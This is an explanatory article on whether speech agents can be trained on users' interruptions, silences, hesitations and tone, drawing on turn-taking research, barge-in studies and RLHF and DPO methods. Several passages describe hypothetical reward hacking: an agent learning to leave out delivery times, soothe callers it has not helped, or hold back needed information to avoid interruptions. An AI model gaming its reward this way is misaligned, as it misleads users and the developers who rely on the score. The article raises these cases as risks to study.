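# Interruptions, hesitations and tone of voice as reward signals for speech agents

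## What does it mean to use a person's voice as a reward?

A speech agent is an AI system that holds spoken conversations, either to do a task or just to talk. Besides what they say, users reveal their reactions by interrupting, falling silent, laughing and changing their tone. Developers can record these reactions and treat them as implicit feedback, which is evidence of a user's opinion that comes from behaviour instead of a requested rating. They can then turn this feedback into a reward signal, which is either a number that the model is trained to increase or a preference between two responses that it is trained to follow.

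Suppose a woman phones an online shop to exchange a jigsaw and correct her address. The shop's speech agent asks which she would like to do first, and she says "Jigsaw first" before it finishes the question. It offers her another puzzle, and she slowly says, "That could work..." She laughs when the agent mispronounces the name of her street. Near the end, it tells her delivery will take ten days, and she sighs.

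A developer could put a number on all four reactions, but it's hard to know whether each number should be positive or negative. The interruption comes from a sample call in *τ-Voice* (2026), a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. The model's prompt tells it to consider whether it has heard enough to have an answer ready. An interruption like that suggests the agent's question was clear, so a developer who took off a point for it would penalise the agent for doing well. The slow answer may mean the customer has an objection she hasn't voiced. The laugh could be friendly or scornful, and the sigh may be about the courier rather than the agent.

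A turn is one party's stretch of talk. Silence between one party's turn and the other's is a gap, and silence inside a turn is a pause, so the silence after "That could work..." is a pause if she goes on and a gap otherwise. Overlap is any stretch in which both parties speak at once, whoever started it. A barge-in is speech the user begins while the agent is still speaking. A backchannel is a short sign of listening, such as "uh-huh", that does not try to take the turn. Prosody is the pitch, loudness, rhythm and voice quality of someone's speech, and vocal affect is the emotion that a voice expresses or that a listener or classifier attributes to it.

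### What the agent hears

The older design for a speech agent is a chain in which speech recognition turns the user's audio into text, a language model writes a reply, and speech synthesis reads the reply aloud. Commercial systems often split the middle step further. *Reward-Driven Interaction* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DuerOS, Baidu's voice assistant, may rewrite the recognised text, then works out what kind of request it is, retrieves a matching item and composes a response. If a user sighs and slowly says "that could work", the language model in a plain chain receives the words but not how slowly she said them, and it may not receive the sigh. A developer who wants to use those reactions has to add a component that processes the audio itself.

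Chains also need a rule for when to talk. Traditionally, after about 300 milliseconds of silence, the system assumes the user has finished, according to *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

A full-duplex model does not follow that rule, because it listens and speaks at the same time. Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, converts sound into tokens, the discrete units that language models predict. Every 80 milliseconds it predicts a piece of its own speech, a piece of text to guide that speech, and a piece of the user's speech. Overlapping speech is therefore ordinary input, and Lu and colleagues report that Moshi's delay is about 200 milliseconds in practice. A model that receives the audio may still miss the sigh, though, because some kinds of audio token keep what the user said and lose the prosody. Moshi's first token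 at each step carries meaning, and seven more carry the remaining acoustic detail.

Full-duplex models have only partly replaced the chain. Lu and colleagues list new modular systems from 2025 and 2026, whose developers defend them on delay, cost and ease of inspection. The survey also reports that many systems mistake a backchannel for a barge-in and stop talking. This matters for rewards because a developer who counted interruptions from such a system's logs would include some that no user intended.

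### Rewards and preference pairs

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains it with a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. Over many attempts it shifts towards whatever earned points, and ends up heating the room when the room is cold. With a language model the "action" is usually a whole reply, and the points usually come from a reward model, a second model that has learned to predict human judgements. Training then looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

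$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is the reply and $r$ is the reward. The first term is the average reward over the replies the model gives. The second term measures how far the model has drifted from its starting version, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for drifting. In the jigsaw call, $r$ might be minus one for each sigh.

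The other common method needs no score, only a preference pair: two replies to the same conversation, one of them marked as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the Bradley–Terry model, which links such choices to hidden rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Two replies with equal rewards each win half the time, and a reply whose reward is one point higher wins 73% of the time. Developers usually fit a reward model to a large set of recorded choices, then train the language model to earn high rewards from it. Rafailov and colleagues showed how to skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the choices, making preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones.

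This second method works poorly for phone calls. The woman heard one reply and sighed, and nobody knows how she would have reacted to another. To get a pair, the developer must either generate the missing reply and guess her reaction, or compare her with a different caller, who may sigh more or less than she does.

### Finding faults, adapting, training

The least risky use of a vocal reaction is to find faults for people to fix, because a false alarm only takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time. Shen and colleagues sampled 1,000 DuerOS sessions from a month of use. Users were dissatisfied in about 330 of them, but the model meant to predict dissatisfaction had caught only about 100. Speech-recognition errors made up nearly half of the misses, so the engineers knew where to work. The system relied mostly on clues such as repeated requests and the time between turns, but a sigh could serve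 the same purpose.

An agent can also adapt within the conversation. DuerOS predicts whether the user will like a reply before delivering it, and asks a clarifying question if the prediction falls below a threshold. In *Hear2Act*, Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) tested how much hearing the user's voice could improve such decisions. They wrote 480 scenarios in which a simulated user has three unstated needs, and in one condition the user reacts to an unsuitable flight with only a hesitant "That could work...". Two audio-capable models found the best option 14.3% of the time from the transcript alone and 15.1% when they also had the audio. When the models wrote down whether the user sounded settled before deciding what to do, success rose to 39.6%.

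That is a large gain, but *Hear2Act* was designed so that hesitation signals an unresolved need. The experiment measures what an agent could do with a reliable cue, not how reliable the cue is in real callers. If the agent misreads someone, the only harm is one unnecessary question.

The signal has to be far more reliable when it is used to train an agent than when it is used to find faults. Finding faults leaves the agent unchanged, so the signal's past error rate is a fair guide to its future one. Training changes the agent in whatever direction raises the score, even where the score is wrong. The reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants; Lambert calls it "at best a proxy objective". An agent that loses a point for every sigh might learn to explain delivery times better, but it might also learn to leave them out or to soothe a caller it has not helped. Raising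 the measured reward without achieving what it stands for is called reward hacking. The drift penalty in the first formula is a partial defence because, as Rafailov and colleagues explain, it keeps the model near the kinds of reply on which the reward model is accurate. Some developers avoid using the user's reaction altogether. *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses an automated judge to compare the agent's own timing in two candidate turns.

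Using people's reactions as a reward is already difficult in written chats. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied implicit feedback such as "Great job!" or a rephrased request in two large collections of chatbot logs. They found that training a model towards replies that drew praise and away from replies that drew complaints, as an earlier method had done, can make the model worse. In one of the collections, many of the users who gave praise were encouraging a model to carry out harmful tasks.

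Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the pessimism about user feedback. They had models revise faulty replies with and without the user's complaint. On real conversations, a small model fixed the fault in 53% of cases with the complaint and 26% without it. These figures are rough because human checks agreed only weakly with the automatic scoring of these conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that language-model judges often preferred the revision that left the fault in, which would explain why earlier evaluations showed little benefit.

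The case for written feedback seems fairly strong, but it does not apply to sighs, because the gain came from what people wrote. One user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. From that, the model can learn exactly what to change, but a sigh contains no instruction. Even when Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered the written complaints for ones that would hold for everyone who might ask the same question, only 47.9% passed, and the vegan request was not among them.

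### What "satisfaction" can mean

If a developer decides to reward whatever accompanies satisfaction, the reward could be based on at least four things, which can give conflicting results for the same call.

A reward taken from a person's voice could stand for task completion. This is the easiest meaning to defend, but completion is often the hardest to verify. *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs (2020)* points out that a developer can usually compute task success only for tasks set in advance, with simulated or recruited users. Completion can also miss differences in quality. Walker (2011), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, describes ELVIS, a phone agent from the late 1990s that read people their email. Users could finish the test tasks with any version of ELVIS, so a reward for completion alone would not have distinguished a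 tedious version from a pleasant one. Whether users believed they had finished also appeared to predict their satisfaction better than an objective check of their answers.

It could also mean the rating a user gives afterwards. Walker's users answered nine survey questions about things like pace, ease and whether they would use ELVIS again, and she added up the answers. The total doesn't show how users answered each question. In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Siro (2022) had annotators judge recommendation dialogues on six aspects, including relevance, efficiency and interest, and concluded that a single overall rating misses much of what shapes people's impressions.

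A sigh seems closer to what the user feels in the moment, which researchers usually measure by asking someone else to judge it. For *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), 40 annotators read dialogues as text and rated the user's satisfaction at each exchange from one to five. About 83% of the nearly 100,000 ratings were a three. Either most moments in a service dialogue are neutral, or readers cannot tell from the text when they aren't. Either way, labels like these have very little variation for a vocal signal to predict.

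Finally, a conscientious developer may care most about whether the caller was well served, which the caller herself may not know when she hangs up. In the *Hear2Act* dialogues with unspoken needs, text models given only the transcript ended 69.7% of conversations on an option that was not the best fit. The researchers could count those failures because they had written the users' needs themselves. A shop has no such list for its callers and can't work out from a cheerful goodbye whether their needs were met.

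### Four tests for a signal

A vocal reaction has to track satisfaction, which in practice means tracking a satisfaction label, the measure a study predicts, such as a survey score or an annotator's judgement. Walker built her reward with *PARADISE*, a framework that uses linear regression to model user satisfaction from task success and dialogue costs. Four measures together explained 39% of the variation in her users' survey scores. Accurate speech recognition had the largest weight, 0.54, and the share of barge-ins had the smallest, minus 0.09. So interruptions went with lower satisfaction on those calls, but only slightly once the model included the other measures.

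The signal also has to work for different speakers. An average can hide a group for whom the signal means nothing, or the opposite, and an agent trained on that average will adapt to the people whose reactions fit it. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that PARADISE could not distinguish between user groups. One remedy is to measure changes against each speaker's usual pitch, loudness or interruption rate. That requires enough speech from each person to establish what is usual, which a first-time caller to a shop has not provided.

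The developer must also be able to link the reaction to a particular act of the agent. ELVIS received its reward only at the end of a call, so the learning algorithm had to trace it back to the agent's earlier choices. A sigh comes at a definite moment, but its cause may be something the agent said a minute earlier, or a courier, or a child in the room. The sound may also come from someone other than the caller. Of eight full-duplex systems that Lu and colleagues compared, only one had a documented claim to filter out other people's voices.

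The hardest test of a reward signal is whether it still tracks satisfaction after the agent has trained on it, which old recordings can't show. ELVIS was trained with a reward that penalised barge-ins. When six new users made 18 calls to the trained agent, barge-ins averaged 7.8 per call, up from 3.7 in the training calls. Satisfaction also rose, from 27.5 to 31.7 on a scale of 8 to 40, so a developer who looked only at barge-ins would have wrongly concluded that training had made the agent worse. Both increases probably came from how the agent had learned to handle requests that matched several messages. It summarised the messages and began reading the first one aloud, which Walker notes inconveniences users little as long as they can interrupt. Users may simply have been interrupting to skip ahead, though six people are too few to be sure.

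## What does an interruption say about satisfaction?

Callers interrupted ELVIS more often after its training, but they also liked it better, so an interruption is not necessarily a complaint. People constantly talk over each other in conversations that are going well, and the best-known model of turn-taking explains why they can hardly avoid it.

Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson based *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974) on tape recordings of natural conversations. In their model, speakers build turns out of units, each of which may be a sentence, a clause, a phrase or one word. A listener can usually tell roughly where a unit will end before it does. The end of a unit is a transition-relevance place, where somebody else may start talking. Three rules apply there, in order. If the speaker has chosen who goes next, for example by asking someone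 a question, that person has the right and the duty to talk. If the speaker has chosen nobody, the first person to start gets the turn. If nobody starts, the speaker may go on, and the rules apply again at the end of the next unit.

People who follow these rules exactly will still overlap. Two listeners may start at the same time, because the turn goes to whoever starts first. Listeners also predict the end of a unit instead of waiting for silence, so they overlap with a speaker who stretches the last word or adds a few more. In one recording, somebody asks "What's yer name again please sir", and the answer overlaps the polite words at the end. The question was already complete at "again", so the man who answered wasn't intruding.

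Sacks and colleagues (1974) found that the next speaker commonly starts with no gap and no overlap, but they also counted slight overlaps as normal. Heldner and Edlund (2010) note that people often quote the paper for the claim about no gap and no overlap. Overlaps stay short because most begin where the speaker was about to stop anyway. When two people do talk at once, one of them usually breaks off.

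An overlap in the middle of a unit is harder to explain as normal turn-taking, since the rules let the speaker continue until the unit could end. The listener may still be cooperating, for example by giving a backchannel or supplying a name the speaker is trying to remember. In a competitive overlap, both people want the turn, but this doesn't necessarily signal displeasure, because an enthusiastic friend can also compete for it.

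### Interrupting a phone menu

People might drop these manners with a machine, which can't take offence. Heins, Franzke and colleagues (1997), in *Turn-Taking as a Design Principle for Barge-In in Spoken Language Systems*, tested this on 20 adults who had never used speech recognition. Each did 18 to 20 tasks with a telephone service for blocking calls, which gave prompts similar to "To confirm, say okay. To cancel, say cancel." The users interrupted it in 46% of their exchanges. Telling half of them beforehand that they could interrupt made no significant difference.

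Of 872 barge-ins, 788 came at a phrase boundary, and three quarters of those came immediately after the command the user wanted. No user gave a command before the prompt had mentioned it, although users heard the confirmation prompt an average of 16 times. They interrupted because they had heard what they needed. That moment is unusually easy to identify in a menu, which tells callers exactly what to say, and barge-ins in freer conversation may be less predictably timed.

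Some users got lost in the menus when they repeated a task. Several of them said they had interrupted too early because they thought they already knew the options. A learning algorithm that traced those failures back to the interruptions just before them might penalize the prompts, even though the only problem was that users hadn't listened to the end.

A developer can easily compute where in the agent's sentence an interruption fell, but the position won't distinguish contented callers from annoyed ones, because a caller who hears the agent get a number wrong may wait for the end of the phrase before objecting, just as a contented caller may wait before speaking.

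### Why callers cut in

Dialogue researchers usually sort users' interruptions by purpose. *SpokenUS* (Lee, Pyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated user that tests speech agents and interrupts them for three reasons. It may correct an error, as when the agent begins "For two peo..." and the user says "No, it's three." It may ask for detail, as when the agent says "It's nearby..." and the user asks "Which address?" Or it may save time by saying "Thank you!" as soon as it hears "Successfully..."

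When a user interrupts to correct the agent, that is evidence that the agent got something wrong. An interruption to say thank you is evidence that it did its job. A request for more detail is ambiguous. If the user hears "It's nearby" and cuts in to ask for the address, the agent may have given a vague answer, or it may have been about to say the address and was only too slow.

*IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from interruptions, sorts interruptions into six types, and some of them show that a correction doesn't always mean the agent made a mistake. In its "correction" type, users change something they said earlier, as in "Actually wait, use my work email instead". This sounds much like "No, I said four", but here the agent had done as it was told. To tell the two apart, a developer has to check what the caller originally said.

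Their other types of interruption are a cooperative detail or question, impatience, a change of topic, a backchannel such as "mm-hm", and pushback, such as refusing to give information over the phone. Pushback shows that the caller objects to something, but that may be the company's policy rather than the agent's handling of it. Impatience suggests that the reply was too long for this caller, which is a milder fault. It can also be hard to distinguish from efficiency, because "yes, got it" is sometimes a polite way to say "get on with it".

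It is much less clear how common each type is in real calls. Lee and colleagues write that barge-in occurs in up to 25% of responses in spoken dialogue systems, citing Witt's *Modeling user response timings in spoken dialog systems* (2015). That figure is a maximum, but they used it as the rate for selecting exchanges for a possible interruption when they built their training data. They then chose evenly among seven combinations of reason and style, three of which had efficiency as the reason, and a language model rejected interruptions that didn't fit the exchange. The resulting mix reflects these design choices, so it isn't evidence of what share of real interruptions are complaints.

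Other figures vary with what people count. The 46% in the call-blocking study is a share of exchanges. Su, a co-founder of a voice-AI company, puts barge-in at about one in five calls in the blog post *The art of knowing when to shut up*. Because a call can contain many exchanges, that is a far lower rate than it looks beside the others. If callers had an independent 25% chance of interrupting each of ten responses, 94% of calls would contain at least one barge-in.

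### Interruptions that nobody made

Some logged barge-ins aren't interruptions. Komatani, Kawahara and Okuno (2007), in *Analyzing Temporal Transition of Real User's Behaviors in a Spoken Dialogue System*, studied 34 months of calls to a telephone line that told people in Kyoto when their bus would arrive. They counted a barge-in whenever a prompt had not played to the end. By that measure, 26.8% of utterances were barge-ins, and the system misrecognised half of them, compared with 17% of the rest. The researchers attributed many of these to false alarms. Background noise, breathing and whispering could all stop a prompt, and the system sometimes split one hesitant sentence into two.

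Callers may have meant to speak even when their interruption is poorly recognized, because people who interrupt also stumble more. In the call-blocking study, 32 of the 35 inputs with false starts, hesitations or similar trouble were barge-ins.

An agent can interrupt itself if it mistakes its own speech for the caller's. Heins and colleagues had to cancel echoes because the telephone network reflected prompts back down the line. Kennington, Lison and Schlangen (2025) point out in *Prior Lessons of Incremental Dialogue and Robot Action Management* that robots have the same problem with their own loudspeakers. A robot can filter its own speech out of what it hears, or track which voice belongs to whom. A television in the caller's kitchen is harder to handle because it produces real speech in a voice the system hasn't heard before.

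Backchannels such as "mm-hm" cause a different mistake, because the caller did make the sound. The agent should finish its sentence, but Salimi and colleagues found that the GPT audio models they tested did this after only 7% to 31% of backchannels. Google's Gemini 2.5 models did so after 62% to 68%, and the newer Gemini 3 models after only 13% to 32%. When an agent stops for a backchannel and starts its explanation again, its mistake comes after the sound. A penalty for being interrupted would apply to the sentence before the sound, which the caller was happily following.

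### Habit and practice

Callers also differ widely in how often they interrupt. Komatani and colleagues found barge-in rates from 4% to 74% among 12 people who had used the Kyoto line more than 50 times. The system recognised 94% of what each of the two callers at these extremes said. The caller who interrupted least completed 93% of tasks, and the one who interrupted most completed 98%. Task completion isn't the same as satisfaction, but nothing here suggests that the agent served the second caller badly.

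That caller was one of three whose barge-in rates rose steeply as they used the system more. The system had understood these three fairly well from early on, while callers who had more recognition trouble at the start tended to listen to prompts in full. Komatani and colleagues suggest that callers first learn to make themselves understood and only later learn to skip ahead. If so, a rising rate may mean that a regular caller has become good at using the system. But the rate isn't a dependable measure of experience either. Several callers' rates barely changed, and Komatani and Rudnicky (2009), in *Predicting Barge-in Utterance Errors by using Implicitly Supervised ASR Accuracy*, mention expert users who seldom interrupt.

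A per-speaker baseline helps with some of this. Komatani and Okuno (2010), in *Online Error Detection of Barge-In Utterances by Using Individual Users' Utterance Histories*, predicted whether the system had understood each barge-in, using data from 671 callers to the same bus line, identified by phone number. Predictions based on the speech recogniser's confidence score alone were right 90.8% of the time. Adding the caller's recent barge-in rate and an estimate of how well the system usually understood that caller raised this to 92.2%. The gain is small but useful, since it removes about 15% of the remaining errors and needs no human labelling. However, this method only helps screen out bad data and doesn't measure what a caller thought of the agent.

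### An invented example

Suppose that 20% of an agent's responses are bad, and that users cut in on 40% of the bad ones and 15% of the good ones. (These numbers, and all the others in this example, are made up.) Interruptions are then well over twice as likely after a bad response, which sounds like a decent signal. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an interrupted response was bad is

$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{interrupted})=\frac{0.40\times 0.20}{0.40\times 0.20+0.15\times 0.80}=\frac{0.08}{0.20}=0.40$$

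So 60% of interruptions follow a good response. An interrupted response is twice as likely to be faulty as the average response (40% versus 20%), but good responses are four times as common as bad ones. A developer who deducts a point for each interruption will therefore punish good responses more often than bad ones.

The caller's words change the estimate a great deal. Take 1,000 responses, and suppose the interruptions divide up like this:

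| What the caller does | Bad responses (200) | Good responses (800) | Chance the response was bad |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cuts in with "no, I said four" or similar | 50 | 5 | 91% |
| Cuts in with "yes, got it" or similar | 8 | 90 | 8% |
| Cuts in with anything else | 22 | 25 | 47% |
| Doesn't cut in | 120 | 680 | 15% |

With these numbers, a response that a user interrupts with "yes, got it" is more likely to be good than one that nobody interrupts. Counting every interruption as a fault penalizes that response and misses 120 of the 200 bad ones, because nobody interrupted them.

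How strongly an interruption indicates dissatisfaction also depends on the caller. If 20% of responses are bad, an interruption from someone who cuts in on 80% of bad responses and 70% of good ones raises the chance that the response was bad only to 22%. For someone who cuts in on 20% of bad responses and 2% of good ones, the chance rises to 71%. Unfortunately, the Kyoto data suggest that logged barge-ins are least reliable for callers who rarely interrupt, whose apparent interruptions are often a cough or a passing lorry. Among callers with barge-in rates below 20%, the system correctly recognised only 19% of barge-ins, compared with 73% for those with rates between 60% and 80%.

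Interruptions also become a less reliable signal as the agent improves. If training cuts the share of bad responses from 20% to 5% and callers keep the same habits, the chance that an interruption follows a bad response drops from 40% to 12%. The share of interruption penalties that fall on good responses would then rise from 60% to about 88%.

### Which interruptions to count

The best evidence of a fault is a correction that the developer can check against the conversation. For example, the caller said four, the agent said two, and the caller cut in to say four again. The correction also shows which phrase was wrong and supplies the right answer. But it is evidence about only one response, and a caller may still hang up satisfied if the agent fixes the number at once.

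A request for more detail should count less against the agent, and a developer can often check whether the reply was at fault. If the system writes its reply before reading it aloud, the rest of the interrupted reply is available as text. If that text contains the answer, the caller just asked before the agent reached it; otherwise, the reply probably left out something the caller needed. Pushback and impatience are worth sending to a human reviewer, who can work out whether the caller objected to the agent, the policy or the length of the explanation. When callers interrupt to acknowledge what the agent said, change the topic or correct their own mistakes, the interruption isn't evidence that the agent did anything wrong.

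All of this relies on recognising the words, and the Kyoto system did worst on barge-ins. Current recognisers are far better than those of 2005, but a developer should still leave out an interruption whose words are uncertain rather than guess its meaning.

The raw count includes all these cases, so interruptions that signal a complaint and those that just save time would partly cancel out. That may be why barge-ins had so little weight in Walker's model of satisfaction. Companies do use the measure. Decagon, which sells voice agents, calls the barge rate "the scoreboard" in an article about calls from angry customers. Its use there is easier to defend because Decagon's designers also reviewed calls one by one and wrote down the ideal response. When callers are angry and prompts are long-winded, fewer interruptions may well mean better prompts.

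If the number of interruptions were used as a reward without such review, an agent could easily exploit it. Callers in the phone-menu study waited until they heard the command they wanted and then interrupted, so an agent could reduce interruptions by leaving the information each caller needs until the end of its reply.

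## What do silence and hesitation say?

Even if a caller never interrupts, a developer can measure how long she takes to answer. In the jigsaw call, the woman slowly said "That could work..." when the agent offered her another puzzle. Most people would hear reluctance in that, and conversation analysts, who study recordings of everyday talk in fine detail, can explain why.

Analysts call a reply preferred if it goes along with an invitation, offer or request, and dispreferred if it doesn't. The terms describe social convention, not what the person replying wants. In a phone call that analysts often cite, Rose asks why Bea doesn't come and see her sometimes, and before Rose has finished, Bea says she would like to. Later Rose invites her for coffee that morning. Bea starts with some breathing and a "Well", says "that's awfully sweet of you", says she doesn't think she can make it, and explains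 that she has to stay near the phone. Refusals often come with padding like this, which delays the bad news.

Silence can also delay disagreement. In another recording, someone asks whether a place has a good cook and hears nothing for 1.7 seconds. The questioner asks, "Nothing special?" and the other person says, "No." The questioner seems to have taken the silence as a sign that the answer was "no" and reworded the question so that "no" would agree with it.

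### How late is a late reply?

*The Timing and Construction of Preference* (Kendrick and Torreira, 2015) tested whether timing alone could predict a refusal. It examined 195 replies to invitations, offers, requests, proposals and suggestions in recorded phone calls, of which 123 accepted and 72 did not. The most common delay before the first word was about 250 milliseconds for both acceptances and refusals. They differed only among the slowest replies, where 25% of refusals started after about 700 milliseconds, compared with 8.9% of acceptances.

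Those percentages work out to 18 refusals and 11 acceptances. A listener who predicted a refusal after every delay of more than 700 milliseconds would have been right 62% of the time, but would have missed 54 of the 72 refusals. A long delay was a much better sign that the reply would not be a plain yes. Only two of the 29 late replies were plain acceptances, and the other nine acceptances came with a reservation, such as a condition or a grudging tone. Even after 300 milliseconds, fewer than half of the replies were plain, whether yes or no. An agent that hears a late "yes" therefore has a decent reason to ask a follow-up question.

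Listeners seem to use a similar threshold. Kendrick and Torreira describe an experiment by Roberts and Francis (2013), who played people scripted requests and acceptances separated by gaps of 200 to 1,200 milliseconds. Listeners rated the person accepting as significantly less willing to help when the gap grew from 700 to 800 milliseconds.

The start of a reply was often a better sign of refusal than the silence before it. Replies that began with "well" were refusals 78% of the time, compared with 67% for "um", 60% for an audible in-breath and 21% for replies with none of these. Breaths also make the timing ambiguous. Bea's refusal began 151 milliseconds after the invitation if measured to her first sound, but 767 milliseconds after it if measured to "that's". Whether she counts as prompt or reluctant could therefore depend on the settings of a developer's voice detector.

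Twenty-nine late replies is a small sample for setting a threshold. Kendrick and Torreira also left out 33 exchanges, including those in which the first speaker broke the silence by adding something like "Or not." The silence may have been most noticeable in those exchanges. All 195 replies answered something that asked for a commitment, whereas a caller who has just heard a delivery date isn't accepting or refusing anything. People can also refuse without being dissatisfied. Bea turned down the coffee because she was running an advertisement in the paper, and a customer can turn down a substitute jigsaw while being happy with the agent.

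### Quick replies and long gaps

Reply speed may also reflect how well a conversation is going overall. In *Fast response times signal social connection in conversation* (Templeton, Chang and colleagues, 2022), 66 students held 322 ten-minute conversations, mostly with strangers. Each student then watched the recording and moved a slider to show how connected they had felt at each moment. Students felt more connected in conversations with faster replies. Replies that were slower by one standard deviation went with 0.28 standard deviations less connection.

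That result compares whole conversations. Across 30-second stretches within a conversation, the coefficient shrank to −0.03, and in 65 conversations between close friends it was −0.07. A reward for individual replies would have to rely on the much weaker relationship within conversations.

A reward based on how fast the caller replies would also time the wrong speaker. The students' sense of connection depended mainly on how fast their partner replied (−0.22), while their own speed had no clear effect (−0.08). If the same pattern holds with machines, the agent's delay is a better guide to how the caller feels than her own delay is.

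In a further experiment, Templeton and colleagues played clips of six of these conversations to 450 online participants, with the gaps cut to a fifth of their length, left alone or doubled. Listeners thought the speakers were enjoying themselves more when the gaps were short, although the words and voices were identical. So people treat speed as a sign of connection, but this doesn't show that they are right to. The conversations were polite chats between students with no task to complete. The researchers expect that fast replies might mean something else in an argument, where people jump in because they aren't listening.

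Very long gaps mean different things between strangers and between friends. *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends* (Templeton, Chang and colleagues, 2023) examined gaps of more than two seconds in conversations between 261 pairs of strangers and in 65 conversations between friends. Strangers enjoyed a conversation less when it had more of these gaps, and their sense of connection dropped as a gap approached. Friends had more long gaps, and their sense of connection rose before them. Both changes were small, around half a point on a scale of 0 to 100. Three raters who didn't know which pairs were friends also found the strangers' gaps more awkward.

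Someone who calls a shop is presumably more like a stranger. Someone who talks to a companion app every evening might be comfortable with silence, as friends are, but none of the conversations studied involved a machine.

### "Um", "uh" and false starts

Hesitation inside a turn needs separate treatment because it usually comes from trouble with speaking. Clark and Fox Tree (2002), in *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking*, argue that "uh" and "um" are English words that speakers use to announce a short delay and a long one, respectively. In 50 British conversations, a further delay followed "um" 61% of the time and "uh" 29% of the time. They also describe an experiment by Smith and Clark (1993), in which students answered questions such as which sport awards the Stanley Cup. Students who said "um" took 8.8 seconds on average to answer, compared with 2.7 for those who said "uh" and 2.2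 for those who said neither. They said "um" because the answer was hard to remember, not because of what they thought of the questioner.

O'Connell and Kowal (2005) disputed the theory after measuring the pauses in six interviews with Hillary Clinton, where usually no silence followed "um" or "uh". Language Log's *Um, there's timing information in Switchboard?* (2014) revisits the dispute with about 90,000 examples from American phone conversations. Silence followed "um" 74% of the time and "uh" about half the time, but the silences were almost equally long. The post also quotes Finlayson and Corley (2012), who found that people hesitate no more in dialogue than in monologue and doubt that hesitation is a deliberate signal. For a reward, it hardly matters whether people signal trouble deliberately or show it involuntarily, because both are equally poor evidence about the agent.

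Drawn-out words mostly show that the speaker is already having trouble speaking. When people retold a short film, they paused before 64% of the words they stretched but only 14% of comparable words they didn't stretch. Restarts often repair the speaker's own mistake, as when someone in Clark and Fox Tree's recordings changes the name "Jackie" to "Pam". A caller who corrects her own postcode halfway through isn't correcting the agent, and a caller who stutters may restart without having made a mistake.

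Listeners hear doubt in hesitation. *The importance of fillers for text representations of speech transcripts* (2020) found that "um" and "uh" help a model predict how confident a speaker seems to others. But this finding is about listeners' impressions, which don't show why a speaker hesitated. A caller who says "um, yes" when offered a delivery slot may just be unsure whether she is free then.

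"Um" can also mean "don't interrupt me", but not always. At the end of one interview in the British recordings, a woman says "now I have to see the uh", and the interviewer supplies the name. An agent that took every "um" or "uh" as a request to wait would not have helped her.

### Hesitating with a machine

People hesitate far less when they talk to machines. In *Predicting and Managing Spoken Disfluencies During Human-Computer Interaction*, Oviatt (1994) had 44 people do tasks such as car rental and banking with a simulated system whose replies came from a human assistant. She counted fillers, repetitions, false starts and self-corrections. Users made 0.8 to 1.9 of these per 100 words, compared with 3.6 to 8.8 in recordings of speech meant for other people.

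Oviatt's users made 60% to 70% fewer disfluencies when they filled in a structured form by voice than when they had an open workspace and no prompts. Longer utterances also had more disfluencies per word. A penalty for hesitation would therefore push an agent towards questions like "What is your postcode?" and away from "What went wrong?" That isn't always bad, since about two thirds of the users preferred the form. But a caller with an unusual problem needs the open question, and will probably stumble while answering it.

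Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (1999), in *Problem Spotting in Human-Machine Interaction*, examined 443 exchanges in which Dutch train-timetable systems checked what they had understood. The systems either asked directly, as in "Do you want to go to Swalmen?", or included the station in their next question, as in "When do you want to travel to Swalmen?" They had something wrong in 145 of the exchanges.

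Users responded to the question with silence only nine times, six times after an error and three times after a correct question, so a developer who looked for errors in the silences would have found almost none of them. Mostly users spoke, and at greater length than usual. They corrected 73% of the errors in direct questions and 92% of those embedded in another question, and they never "corrected" anything that was right.

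### When the caller says nothing

Those systems had asked a question, so the users owed them a reply. After an agent has simply given an answer, the caller may have nothing to add, and silence can mean many more things. What happens next is often the only way to tell:

| Why the caller may be silent | What would support that reading |
|---|---|
| Satisfied and finished | She says thanks or hangs up, and doesn't contact the shop about this again |
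| Thinking | She says "um", then makes a choice or asks a question that builds on the answer |
| Reading a screen | She reads out an order number or mentions something on the page |
| Distracted | There are other voices in the room, or she asks the agent to repeat itself |
| Confused | She rephrases her request or asks what the agent meant |
| Given up | She asks for a person, or hangs up with the task undone and calls back about it |

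These readings are plausible but unmeasured, and some of the later events are also ambiguous. A caller who returns the next day about the same order probably didn't get the help she needed. If she returns with a new request, she may have liked the agent, or the shop may offer no other way to get in touch. If she never returns, she may be content or may have switched to another shop. The developer also has to recognise her when she calls back, and has to wait at least a day before scoring the silence in her first call.

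Once we know what happened after a silence, the silence itself adds little evidence about whether the agent failed, but it can help locate the failure. If a caller goes quiet for four seconds and then rephrases her request, the answer just before the silence is the one to inspect.

### The agent's own delay

Baidu's DuerOS already uses the time between turns as a clue to dissatisfaction, but some of that time is network delay. As a hypothetical example, suppose that sound takes 250 milliseconds to travel each way between the agent's server and a caller's phone, and that she replies 250 milliseconds after hearing the agent finish. The server records a gap of 750 milliseconds, so a prompt caller exceeds the 700-millisecond mark because of her connection.

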